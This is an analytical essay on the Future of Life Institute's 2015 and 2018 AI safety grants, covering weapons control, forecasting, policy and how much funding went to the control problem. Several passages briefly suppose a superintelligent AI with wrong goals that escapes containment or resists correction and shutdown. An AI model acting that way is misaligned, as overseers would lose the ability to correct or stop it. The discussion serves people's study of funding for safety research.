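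UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research, credits the phrase to Article 36, a British nonprofit that campaigns against weapons it considers unacceptable. The phrase spread quickly. Most of the countries that spoke at a UN meeting in May 2014, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom, stressed the importance of such control, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2014). The United States spoke of "appropriate" levels of human judgment instead.

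The phrase is hard to define because a person can take part in an attack without controlling it in any useful sense. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memo for diplomats, gives the example of an operator who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on and has no other information.

The memo also discusses sensor-fused weapons, which armies already had. A commander picks an area and launches the weapon. The weapon then searches the area for something that matches a stored description, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and strikes the first match. The commander doesn't choose the target. The heat is only a proxy for what the commander wants to hit, and a tractor or school bus may match it too.

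Article 36 argued that the commander's control over such a weapon depends partly on the size of the search area and the length of the search. Suppose the commander has checked that no civilians are nearby, and a bus travels at 50 kilometers an hour. If the weapon searches for two minutes, the bus can enter the area only if it starts within about 1.7 kilometers. If the weapon searches for an hour, the bus could come from 50 kilometers away, so the earlier check provides very little assurance that the area will remain free of civilians.

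In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) proposed three requirements for such control. People must make informed and conscious decisions to use a weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to judge whether the attack is lawful. Testing and training must make the weapon controllable in practice. An operator who merely presses a fire button fails at least the first two requirements. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft too distant to see can meet all three, even though the pilot knows about the target only through sensors and computers.

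Horowitz and Scharre also described a deeper disagreement about the purpose of the standard. Some people see it as a way to ensure that weapons comply with the existing laws of war. On this view, a machine that could reliably tell soldiers from civilians might be acceptable. Others want a separate rule that would make a weapon without meaningful human control illegal even if it complied with every existing law. One of their reasons is the "accountability gap": if a weapon malfunctions and kills civilians, there may be nobody who chose those targets and can answer for the deaths.

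Roff planned to bring computer scientists, roboticists, ethicists, lawyers and diplomats together to develop a framework for the concept. It would cover the values behind human control and the rules for designing a weapon's hardware and software. Roff's team would also build a free public dataset of existing and emerging semi-autonomous weapons, recording which functions each weapon performs by itself and how people control it.

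The dataset was probably the most useful part of the plan. A definition that sounds reasonable may turn out to forbid missiles that armies have used for decades, or to permit nearly everything. With a list of real weapons, diplomats could check which ones a proposed definition would forbid. But the dataset can only describe current practice, and the two camps disagree about whether that practice is acceptable.

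Roff's partner was Article 36. According to Article 36's *Future of Life Institute funding study of meaningful human control*, the results would go into the talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. This gave the research an unusually direct route to the people who might use it. But Article 36 was a founding member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, so governments that opposed a ban could dismiss the findings as advocacy.

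This grant was separate from FLI's open letter on autonomous weapons, which appeared on July 28, four weeks after the awards. The letter was a campaign and received no money from the grant program. Its signers warned of an arms race and predicted that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" because they would be cheap and need no rare materials. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, reported that more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and 11,000 other people had signed by the following day.

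The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) ends with a call to ban "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The limits of that ban depended on the definition of "meaningful human control", which Roff had just received a grant to work out. The letter excludes cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones, but a sensor-fused weapon arguably fits its description of a weapon that selects and attacks targets without human intervention.

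The question also applies to AI outside weapons. Paul Christiano, whose project on human oversight was among the technical awards, used the same phrase for AI in general and noted that such control becomes more limiting and expensive as AI becomes more capable. A defense system that must stop a missile within seconds already comes close to this problem.

### The Oxford-Cambridge policy center

Nick Bostrom's $1.5 million award was for a joint center of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and CSER at Cambridge. CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015) names Bostrom and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as its leaders. The center was to develop policies that governments and companies could adopt to reduce the long-term risks of AI and increase its benefits.

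In its proposal, Bostrom's team mainly argued that policy for superintelligence could not wait until the technology was in use, because safety strategies might take decades to put in place. With earlier technologies such as nuclear fission, policy often came afterward, and the world had to live with the danger in between. The team worried about both irresponsible governments and the power of the technology itself.

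A simple model shows why good intentions may not be enough. Two laboratories are racing to build a very capable AI. A careful winner has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, and a hasty winner has a 20% chance. If there is no disaster, the winner gains 100 and the loser gains nothing. If there is a disaster, each loses 100. Two laboratories that take the same approach are equally likely to win, but a hasty laboratory always beats a careful one. The table shows one laboratory's expected payoff.

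| | The other is careful | The other is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| This laboratory is careful | 42.5 | −20 |
| This laboratory is hasty | 60 | 20 |

Whatever the other does, each laboratory does better by being hasty. Both therefore end up with 20 instead of 42.5, and the chance of disaster is 20% instead of 5%. A safety rule that applied to both would make both better off if each could check that the other was obeying it. A rule in only one country could make the careful laboratory fall behind without reducing the danger. A policy center would have to consider how laboratories would react before recommending anything.

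The proposal was to "formulate, analyze, and test" policies before the technology existed. Researchers can analyze such policies in advance but cannot really test them, and a policy written decades early may rest on wrong guesses. For instance, licensing the owners of the largest computers would do little if a small team could build superintelligence on ordinary machines.

The sources describe the center's work slightly differently. The original summary, Future of Life Institute's *Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, has "Policy" in its title, but FLI's list of awards omits the word. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) describes the grant as funding "policy and technical research" by computer scientists, mathematicians, philosophers and policy analysts. According to the announcement, the grant would make Bostrom's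 institute the largest in the world working on the long-term prospect of AI smarter than people.

### Fault trees and a model of what to fund

Four smaller awards, totaling $293,930, went to projects on how advanced AI might arrive, how dangerous it would be and what to do first.

Seth Baum ($100,000, through the nonprofit Social & Environmental Entrepreneurs) planned to study AI risk with methods engineers use for nuclear reactors and aircraft, including fault trees. A fault tree starts from an accident and works back through the failures that could cause it, showing where several must happen together and where any one is enough.

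Suppose a disaster requires that people build superintelligence (50% likely), that its goals are wrong (40%) and that containment fails. Containment fails if a person lets the system out or if the barrier has a technical flaw, each 30% likely. The chance that at least one of these happens is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51%. The chance of disaster is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.51, or about 10%. Baum would also use influence diagrams, which add people's decisions to the model. For example, if governments required safety measures that halved the chance of wrong goals, the risk would fall to about 5%.

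Nobody knows the real percentages, but some comparisons are possible without them. Where several failures must all occur, halving the probability of any one halves the total risk. A planner can therefore focus on whichever is easiest to halve.

The calculation is less reliable when the failures affect one another. A superintelligent system with the wrong goals might try to escape, so its containment could fail 90% of the time instead of 51%. The risk would then be 18%, almost double the first answer. Fault trees work best for parts that fail by accident, and Bostrom argues that a superintelligence would not fail that way.

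Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford received $119,670 to estimate how much good an extra dollar would do in each kind of AI safety work. According to the technical abstract published by the Future of Life Institute, the answer depends on when human-level AI arrives, what design it uses and whether something more capable soon replaces it.

There are reasons to focus on human-level AI arriving soon and reasons to focus on it arriving much later. Researchers are "near-sighted", meaning they find better answers to problems close at hand. Work to prepare for an early arrival also has to happen now, while later researchers can help prepare for a distant one. But if human-level AI is far off, there is time to train people and develop theory that will make later work more productive.

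An example with invented numbers shows how these considerations combine. Suppose there is a 20% chance that human-level AI arrives early, after the world has spent $20 million on preparing for it, and an 80% chance that it arrives late, after $400 million. Suppose also that every doubling of the money spent on a scenario adds the same amount of safety. The value of an extra dollar is then proportional to the probability of the scenario divided by the total spent on it:

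early: 0.2 / 20 = 0.01; late: 0.8 / 400 = 0.002.

A dollar for the early scenario does five times as much good, even though that scenario is only a quarter as likely. Nobody has measured how much extra research a dollar spent on training today leads to later, but if it leads to ten dollars' worth, the dollar's value in the late scenario rises to 0.02 and training becomes the better choice.

Cotton-Barratt planned to take some timing estimates from existing studies and ask experts for others. To measure near-sightedness, the project would examine how well people in the past had predicted the solutions to problems they did not yet face. The results would come too late for the first round, but they would be directly useful to FLI, which still had $4 million of Musk's pledge to allocate.

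### Brains, supercomputers and sudden jumps

Katja Grace's AI Impacts ($49,310) collected evidence about when AI might match people at nearly everything, and what would happen then. It published its findings online for a general audience.

Grace's team compared the brain with supercomputers using traversed edges per second, a measure of how many links in a large network a computer can follow each second. This may be a fairer comparison than counting arithmetic operations, because much of what a brain does is pass signals between neurons. Suppose a computer that matched the brain on this measure cost $10,000 an hour to run, and the price fell tenfold every decade. After 30 years it would cost $10 an hour, less than many workers are paid. Human-level AI would also need the right software, so the comparison can help estimate when the hardware will be affordable, but not when human-level AI will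 exist.

AI Impacts also looked for sudden jumps in the history of other technologies. For example, a technology that has been improving by 10% a year and then suddenly becomes nearly seven times better has made about 20 years of progress at once. If such jumps are rare, policymakers have more reason to expect some warning before AI becomes very capable. The researchers also have to count the technologies that never jumped, because a collection of only dramatic cases would make jumps look common.

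Grace wrote that the project no longer urgently needed support. Its results could help several other teams. Baum and Cotton-Barratt, for example, both needed estimates of timing.

Bart Selman of Cornell ($24,950) took a theoretical approach to forecasting. His project was a hard case for FLI's eligibility rules. While Grace looked for patterns in past progress, Selman wanted to calculate how quickly the computing needed for different kinds of thinking grows. The rate may differ between them, so AI might pass people quickly at recognizing patterns but much more slowly at long-range planning. A single date for "superhuman AI" would hide that difference.

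### Workshops and a summit

Wendell Wallach received $180,000 for three workshops to be held by the Hastings Center, a bioethics research institute. FLI listed the award under Yale. Wallach argued that researchers in different fields were working on parts of the same problem without knowing about one another. Among the grantees, for example, Daniel Weld, who had a technical award, needed a definition of "harm" that a planning program could use, while Asaro needed one for courts.

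The workshops would produce a joint research plan, a special report in the center's journal and two public symposia. The workshops' value would depend on whether participants changed their own research afterward, which is harder to check than whether the meetings took place.

Moshe Vardi of Rice University ($69,000) proposed a one-day summit on AI and the future of work in Washington in spring 2017. The speakers would include technologists, economists, sociologists and humanities scholars. Vardi chose Washington so that policymakers and the heads of funding agencies would come, and hoped to replace alarmist news coverage with an informed national debate. The summit cost almost as much as Webb's research on what policy should be. It might still be good value if it led a federal agency to fund the subject, since even a small federal program would be far larger than FLI's.

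### Training students with research money

The last two awards paid for teaching. Anna Salamon of the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that runs courses in clear thinking, received $111,757, mainly for a 2016 workshop for 45 promising AI students and recent PhDs. Salamon argued that even very intelligent people have biases that can distort their judgment about the risks of AI. A student who has spent years on a method, for instance, has a motive to believe it is safe. The organizers would stay in touch with the participants afterward and help them work together.

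Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford received $88,050 for the Summer Program in Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC), a two-week course for exceptionally gifted high school students, such as competitors in the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to the Future of Life Institute, it took 30 to 35 students each summer. Many of the classes would cover AI and related technical subjects, and two would cover AI's effects on society. Three of the five people who founded the program in 2012, Steinhardt, Salamon and Christiano, won awards in this round.

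The case for funding such courses from a research budget is that AI safety lacked researchers as well as money. Each course cost roughly $2,500 to $3,000 per student, if each grant covered one course. FLI's three-year projects cost about $60,000 a year. At that rate, Steinhardt's course would have paid for itself if it led one student to spend two years on useful safety research that would otherwise not have happened. A whole career of such research would be worth far more than the course cost. Open Philanthropy, which supported the program separately, reasoned similarly. It expected the course to broaden the horizons of students with extremely high potential, and was particularly interested in whether it would make them more aware of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

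The organizers picked students who were likely to do well anyway, and some of them would have found their way to AI safety without a course, so counting successful graduates can't show what the course added. The organizers could have measured this by choosing twice as many suitable applicants as they had places for, admitting half of them at random, and comparing the two groups some years later. Neither published proposal mentions such a comparison.

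It is also uncertain whether a short course improves people's judgment for long, or whether better general reasoning leads to better AI research. A panel of scientists is better able to judge a plan for a proof or an experiment than a plan to change how students think. Salamon also wanted to spread "community norms" along with skills. If those norms include shared opinions about which risks matter, students may learn to agree with their teachers more than to reason well, and a young field needs people who question its assumptions.

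Salamon's workshop was easier to justify as research spending than Steinhardt's course. Its students already worked in AI and could apply what they learned within a year or two, and FLI's call had suggested schools for young AI researchers. Most of Steinhardt's students were probably most of a decade away from a doctorate, and many would choose other fields. His course makes more sense if advanced AI is decades away, in which case Cotton-Barratt's model would also tend to favor training.

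## Whether the breadth of the awards weakened work on control

Six of the 37 awards, totaling about a tenth of the money, funded technical research on overseeing and correcting AI systems, or on keeping them safe while they change themselves. A reader convinced by Bostrom's book might ask why FLI spent the rest on subjects such as trading programs, tax policy and image classifiers. Whether that was a mistake depends on what counts as work on control and what the money would otherwise have funded.

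### Three meanings of "control"

Bostrom's control problem concerns AI that is more capable than its makers and may have both a reason and the ability to resist correction. FLI's call used "control" more broadly, as a heading for what people can do when any running system goes wrong. In the debate about weapons, "meaningful human control" is a standard for how armies use force.

The obstacle to control is different in each case. The driver of a self-driving car may be too slow or too poorly informed to take over safely, even though the car doesn't resist. A missile can follow its commands exactly and still not be under meaningful human control, because the commander who launched it had no good idea what it would hit. Some governments may accept that lack of control for a military advantage. A superintelligent machine with the wrong goal would look for ways around its makers' attempts to stop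 it.

Work on control in the wider senses shouldn't automatically count as work on Bostrom's problem. A better warning signal can help the driver, and a treaty may restrain governments, but either would do little about a machine that had a motive to avoid being shut down. The clearest examples of this wider work are Heather Roff's study of weapons and Manuela Veloso's work on robots that explain themselves so that people can correct them. Adding these to the six would bring the total to eight awards and 15% of the money, but neither project was about a machine that resists control.

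### How much of the money went to control

The complaint about breadth concerns AI more capable than people, and there are at least three ways to count the awards that dealt with such AI. The award amounts come from the list in the Future of Life Institute's annual report for 2015.

| What counts | Awards | Amount | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical work on oversight, correction and self-modification | 6 | $681,800 | 10% |
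| The same, plus value learning | 9 | $1,271,739 | 19% |
| Any project whose published title, summary or abstract mentions human-level or superhuman AI | 13 | $3,005,214 | 45% |

The narrowest count covers the projects of Fallenstein, Steunebrink, Herd, Christiano, Weller and Kumar. It is too strict a measure of work on Bostrom's problem because it leaves out value learning, which attempts his preferred remedy of giving the machine the right goals. The 19% figure, which includes the projects of Russell, Evans and Sotala, is therefore the better measure of technical work.

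The 45% figure comes from the project descriptions that the Future of Life Institute published with its announcement. Two of the 13 awards are doubtful cases. Fallenstein's summary for lay readers refers only to "powerful AI systems", though the title and abstract explicitly mention superintelligence. The description of Wooldridge's project on a code of ethics mentions superintelligence only in the abstract. Without these two, the count falls to 11 awards and the share to 39%.

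A mention of superhuman AI is also weak evidence of what a project is about. Half of the $3 million went to the Oxford-Cambridge policy center, and other awards in this group paid for forecasting or for teaching students to reason. Only six of the 13 projects are among the nine technical projects in the second row, and those six received 15% of the money. The test also misses projects. For example, Christiano's summary never mentions superhuman AI, but his method was meant for systems too capable for people to check each decision.

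The second and third rows together make up 16 awards and 49% of the money, so about half of the program had no explicit connection with very capable AI, even on a generous count.

The narrowest share, 10%, may be a little low because Bostrom's center also did some technical work. If a quarter of its grant went to that work, the share would rise to about 16%. The quarter is only an illustration, since nobody has published how the center divided its money.

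The six control awards were also small, averaging $114,000 compared with $183,000 for the other 16 technical awards. Three were for $50,000 or less. Without the original requests, it is impossible to tell whether the panel cut these budgets or the teams asked for little. Weller, at least, had asked for only one year of funding.

### The dilution argument

The case that FLI spread its money too thinly has four premises:

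1. Control of very capable AI was the purpose of the program.
2. The money spent on other topics would otherwise have gone to control.
3. FLI turned away good proposals on control.
4. Funding more of them would have done more good than the projects FLI funded instead.

The first premise is partly true. In its call for proposals, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) stressed the stakes of superhuman AI and gave priority to research that would still help if AI became far more capable. When FLI announced the winners, Tegmark said he wanted them to work on the "real issues posed by future AI". Jaan Tallinn compared building advanced AI to launching a rocket, which needs steering as well as acceleration.

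But the same call was open to any project that would make AI more robust or more beneficial, and the program planned to spend half the money outside computer science. Roff argued in her summary that AI in weapons was "not a problem for the distant future". Control of very capable AI was therefore a priority of the program but not its sole purpose. A donor might feel misled by the awards after reading only the opening of the call, but reading the list of topics should prevent that.

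#### Where the money would have gone

Once FLI had set a budget of $6 million, money given to one project was unavailable to others. In that sense the second premise is right.

A narrower program might not have received the $6 million. The open letter that prompted Musk's pledge committed its signers to very little about superintelligence. A letter about superintelligence alone would probably have attracted fewer signatures, and perhaps no pledge. But Musk had worried about AI for years and might have funded a narrower program anyway.

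The fairer comparison is with a call limited to very capable AI, which FLI could have published once Musk had promised the money. Musk's $6 million would probably still have been available. Open Philanthropy's $1.2 million would have been less certain, because the funder wanted to attract mainstream academics and widen the range of approaches, and a narrow call would have done less to achieve either aim.

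Spending on other topics in 2015 also didn't prevent FLI from funding work on control later. It still had $4 million of the pledge, and teams that missed out could apply again.

#### What is known about the rejected proposals

The third premise is the hardest to check because the rejected proposals are confidential. Some evidence supports it. Open Philanthropy thought $6 million was too little to fund all the promising proposals, some strong teams withdrew, and seven of the 11 proposals that Dario Amodei supported won no award. Any of these might have been about control, but Open Philanthropy has not disclosed their topics.

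Other evidence suggests that the breadth of the awards did not weaken work on control. Open Philanthropy intended its grant to cover all the proposals the panel considered strongest. If it did, no control proposal that the panel rated that highly went unfunded. The best-known groups in the field also did well. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had two proposals in the competition and received two awards. Together, it and the Oxford-Cambridge center received $1.8 million, or 27% of the total.

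But that ranking was the panel's judgment, and reviewers from other fields may have marked down an unfamiliar idea about superintelligence. A good proposal from an unknown researcher could have been rejected for this reason, and more money from Open Philanthropy would not have changed that.

The small number of control awards is at least as likely to have resulted from a shortage of applicants as from the breadth of the awards. Hardly anyone worked on the problem in January 2015, and newcomers had less than six weeks to think of a project and write a summary. FLI may also have had money to spare, since the $481,170 not accounted for in the list of awards would have paid for nine more projects the size of Christiano's. But the terms of Musk's gift may have made some of that money unusable, so the unexplained sum doesn't prove that FLI had run out of good proposals.

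Breadth could also have hurt control by making the grants smaller. The three machine ethics awards cost $675,000, about as much as the six control awards combined. Without them, FLI could have roughly doubled the budget of every control project. For a team with $36,750 or $50,000, that might have meant paying somebody to work on the problem for most of a year instead of a few months. This seems a more plausible harm than the rejection of excellent control proposals, because the small grants are on record.

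The loss of attention is harder to measure. FLI's announcement singled out a handful of projects, including Fallenstein's on superintelligence, the work on learning human preferences and the policy center, so FLI was not hiding the subject. But it presented them alongside work on robots that explain themselves and a study of the economy, all as research on keeping AI "robust and beneficial". A reader could easily conclude that these were versions of one problem, and that progress on any of them was progress on the hardest one.

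#### Whether more control research would have been worth more

The fourth premise depends mostly on how likely it is that control is the approach that matters. Suppose only one of five approaches to making AI safe will turn out to be important, and the four other than control are equally likely to be that one. The best way to divide the money also depends on how quickly extra spending becomes less useful. If results grow with the square root of spending, each approach should get money in proportion to the square of its probability of being the important one. If every doubling of spending adds the same amount to the results, each approach's share of the money should equal that probability.

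| Chance that control is the approach that matters | Best share for control if results grow with the square root of spending | Best share for control if every doubling adds the same amount |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 10% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 40% | 64% | 40% |
| 60% | 90% | 60% |

For example, if control has a 40% chance, each of the other four has 15%. Control's square is 0.16 and the other four squares add up to 4 × 0.0225 = 0.09, so control gets 0.16 / 0.25 = 64%.

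Someone who thinks control has a 10% or 20% chance of being what matters should be fairly content with the 10% to 19% of its funding that FLI spent on it. Someone who puts the chance at 60% would want at least three times as much. A specialist in software verification and a follower of Bostrom could therefore disagree completely about the same awards, even if each reasoned correctly from their own estimate.

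The table leaves out what other funders spend. Companies and government agencies already paid for work on reliable software, while hardly anyone paid for research on machines that accept correction. Suppose others were spending $20 million on each of the four other approaches and $2 million on control. If all five were equally likely to matter and every doubling of spending added the same benefit, an extra dollar for control would do ten times as much good as an extra dollar for any of the others. FLI accepted this reasoning in principle, since it wanted to fund what others would not.

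Whether the breadth of the awards weakened work on control is hard to judge, because it depends partly on whether government agencies would have funded the other topics without FLI. Open Philanthropy noted in 2017 that DARPA had started a program on AI that can explain its decisions. The National Science Foundation had also invited research on AI systems that monitor and assess themselves, in language similar to FLI's. If the agencies would have done this anyway, FLI's awards on transparency and failure detection gave that work only a head start, and the money would have been better spent on control. If FLI helped persuade them, its broad program may have attracted far more money than it spent.

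There is some evidence of influence in the second case. Stuart Russell argued for including the language in the foundation's call, and its program director had contacted him partly because of the open letter. But the letter came before the grants and might have had the same effect without them. For DARPA's program, Open Philanthropy suspected a connection but had no specific information about one.

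At least some of the robustness projects were also useful for control. Suppose a household robot's only goal is to do what its owner wants, and it has a plan with an 80% chance of being good, worth 10 points, and a 20% chance of being harmful, worth −60. If the robot acts at once, the expected result is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4 points. If it first waits for the owner, who will stop a harmful plan, and loses 1 point for the delay, the expected result is 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 points, so it waits.

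An overconfident robot that puts the chance that its plan is good at 99% expects 9.3 points from acting and 8.9 from waiting, so it acts. Whether this robot accepts correction depends on how well it judges its own uncertainty, which Brian Ziebart and Fuxin Li were studying. But better judgment leads the robot to wait only because its goal is to do what its owner wants. The kind of machine Bostrom worried about, one with a fixed, wrong goal, has no reason to ask, however accurately it judges its chances.

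### The case for breadth

In 2015, Open Philanthropy defended the breadth of the awards, arguing that it was too early to tell which research would matter. It wanted people from many backgrounds to work on different parts of the problem, and was pleased that the proposals differed from one another and from earlier work on AI safety.

The difference from earlier work matters for the dilution argument because the few small groups that had produced much of the existing research on the control problem shared many assumptions. For example, they assumed that advanced AI would pursue an explicit goal as effectively as it could. If those assumptions were wrong, more money for the same groups would have funded more research with the same flaw.

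With low confidence, Open Philanthropy favored work on transparency, meta-reasoning (how a system decides how much to think before acting), robustness to changes in context, calibration of uncertainty, and general forecasting. It also thought early attempts at value learning might inform later work, and mentioned the projects led by Russell, Evans and Christiano.

On a rough matching by subject, seven awards fit the first list: those of Veloso, Russell, Dietterich, Liang, Ziebart, Li and Grace. They received $1.3 million, or 19% of the money. The nine awards for control and value learning received the same share, but only Russell's project belongs to both groups. Open Philanthropy had entered the field because of the risks of advanced AI, yet much of the research it liked best was outside the control awards.

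Breadth could also help the field grow. A professor of verification is unlikely to take up the theory of shutdown buttons for $100,000, but might try a neighboring problem and get to know the people who work on the harder one. Open Philanthropy wrote in its 2017 review that the program had led researchers in nearby fields to consider what they could do about safety, and had made the subject more respectable. It was unsure how large these benefits were, but as a rough indication cited FLI's count of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organized or attended. Those figures show that many researchers came across the subject, but not how many changed what they worked on.

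### Open Philanthropy's second thoughts

A broad program helps with control only if some of the people it attracts shift their work toward control. By 2017, Open Philanthropy had become somewhat more concerned that this was not happening, and that proposals nominally relevant to safety were continuing work the researchers would have done anyway. It would have preferred attempts to find or solve "open problems in AI control or reliability".

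Open Philanthropy put reliability next to control, so its complaint was about funding work on either topic that researchers would have pursued anyway. A robustness project that asked a new question would have satisfied it. FLI had promised in 2015 to refuse research recast to fit the program, so the worry was that it had failed to recognize some of it. Open Philanthropy gave no examples and did not estimate how many projects were affected.

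It also rated some of the projects without naming most of them:

| Projects | Number | Open Philanthropy's view in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the growth of the field | 4 | Particularly likely to be beneficial |
| Other promising projects | 9 | Might have funded them itself; unlikely to have happened without the program |
| Policy and strategy | 6 | Unlikely to have funded them itself; at least some might have happened anyway |
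| People and groups in the effective altruism community | 8 | Somewhat likely to have done similar work anyway |
| Courses by the Center for Applied Rationality and SPARC | 2 | Likely to be valuable; it later funded both separately |

The numbers add up to 29, and some projects may appear in more than one row, so at least eight of the 37 awards received no rating. Open Philanthropy was as cautious about its view of the policy projects as Daniel Dewey was about the first two rows.

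The ratings weaken one part of the dilution argument, the assumption that money for control specialists was bound to be the most useful. The eight grants to people in the effective altruism community probably included several on control or closely related subjects, since that community had taken an early interest in the risks of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy thought these recipients would have been somewhat likely to do similar work without FLI. If so, another $100,000 for a committed specialist might have changed less than the same sum for a professor who had never considered the subject. This isn't decisive, because a specialist with more money can work faster or hire someone.

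Open Philanthropy's view of the policy projects complicates any defense of FLI that relies on the 45% figure. The six projects very likely included the four listed earlier under policy and strategy, namely Bostrom's center and the projects of Cotton-Barratt, Baum and Grace. Those four received 59% of the money awarded to projects mentioning human-level or superhuman AI. Most of the spending that looked directly relevant to superintelligence therefore went to projects that Open Philanthropy would probably not have supported. Open Philanthropy gave no reason, so it is unclear whether the organization doubted the value of policy research in general or only of these proposals.

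Grace's project is puzzling because Open Philanthropy had named forecasting among its favorite subjects two years before. Either it had changed its mind, it liked the subject better than her project, or it had not counted Grace among the six. Without her, the share would be 57%.

### The narrower competition of 2018

Unlike its first competition, the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) second was limited to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can outperform people at all cognitive tasks, or learn to (*2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition*, 2017). FLI explained that the field had grown considerably since 2015, but that many of the newcomers worked on fairly short-term problems with existing systems and few resources went to the problems of AGI.

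The test for near-term research became much stricter in 2018. Such work had been eligible in its own right in 2015, but now applicants who did not address AGI directly had to explain why their work was "a necessary stepping stone" toward making it safe. Benjamin Rubinstein's software for attacking learning systems, for example, would easily have met the 2015 rule, but in 2018 Rubinstein would have had to argue that nobody could make AGI safe without something like it.

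FLI kept the test of impact per dollar and all eight factors, and it again refused to fund existing research recast to fit the call. It added a ninth factor for engaging researchers in other parts of the world. It expected about 70% of the money to go to computer science and related technical fields, up from 50%, and it offered no center grants.

The Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019) gives the number of applicants and the sums. *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) lists the ten winners.

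| | 2015 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | about 300 | 181 |
| Amount requested | $105 million | $47 million |
| Amount awarded | $6.7 million | $2.0 million |
| Awards | 37 | 10 |
| Share of applicants who won | 12% | 6% |
| Median project grant | about $130,000 | about $222,000 |
| Share for oversight, correction and self-modification | 10% | 25% |
| The same, plus value learning | 19% | 43% |

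The last two figures for 2018 are rough because they are based mainly on project titles. Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University received $276,000 for a formal study of the control problem, more than any of the six control awards of 2015. Owain Evans, also a winner in 2015, received $225,000 for a project on amplifying human thinking so that AGI could scale up safely, counted here as oversight. The value-learning figure consists of grants to Stefano Ermon and Dorsa Sadigh, both of Stanford. Although the 2018 call was limited to AGI, a quarter of the money went to governance and the dynamics of an AI race rather than to technical work.

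Work on control received a much larger share of the funding in 2018 than in 2015, but a smaller amount. Awards for oversight, correction and self-modification came to $681,800 in 2015 and $501,000 in 2018. With value learning included, the totals were $1.27 million in 2015 and $851,000 in 2018. If breadth helped make the first round so large, the extra money may have made up for control's smaller share. However, both rounds drew on Musk's original $10 million, so the size of each was partly FLI's choice.

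FLI had planned from the start to fund a broad range of work and then concentrate on the most promising areas, so the change of focus isn't an admission that the first round had been too broad. Viktoriya Krakovna, one of FLI's founders, told Conn that the first round had promoted "a diverse set of topics in AI safety", and expressed no regret about it. But the reason FLI gave for the new focus differed somewhat from its original plan. It cited what other funders were neglecting, and did not claim that the long-term projects of 2015 had turned out best.

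Open Philanthropy also supported a more technical competition, giving FLI $100,000 mainly to organize and run a call for technical research on the risks of advanced AI. This was probably the 2018 round.

Ermon's awards fit the hopes of those who wanted a broad start. His 2015 award was for reliable probabilistic reasoning, with no mention of advanced AI beyond better self-driving cars and similar machines. In 2018 he won $100,000 for work on value alignment. The first grant may have drawn him toward this harder problem, although any applicant to the second call would have had to describe their work as value alignment.

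A narrow call drew 181 applicants in 2018, so it was workable by then, but it might not have been in 2015. If applicants in 2015 had mentioned human-level or superhuman AI at the same rate as winners, about 105 of the 300 teams would have qualified for a narrow round. After paying for the policy center, FLI would have had $4.5 million of Musk's money left for them. It would have had to fund about one applicant in three at the median grant size of 2015, or about one in five at the 2018 size, whereas in 2018 it could choose one in 18.

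This estimate could be wrong in either direction. A narrow call might have attracted people who ignored the broad one. Reviewers may also have favored or disliked proposals about advanced AI, in which case the winners would not be representative of the applicants. But unless the true number was much higher, a narrow competition in 2015 would have had to accept weaker proposals, make much larger grants or keep some of the money for later.
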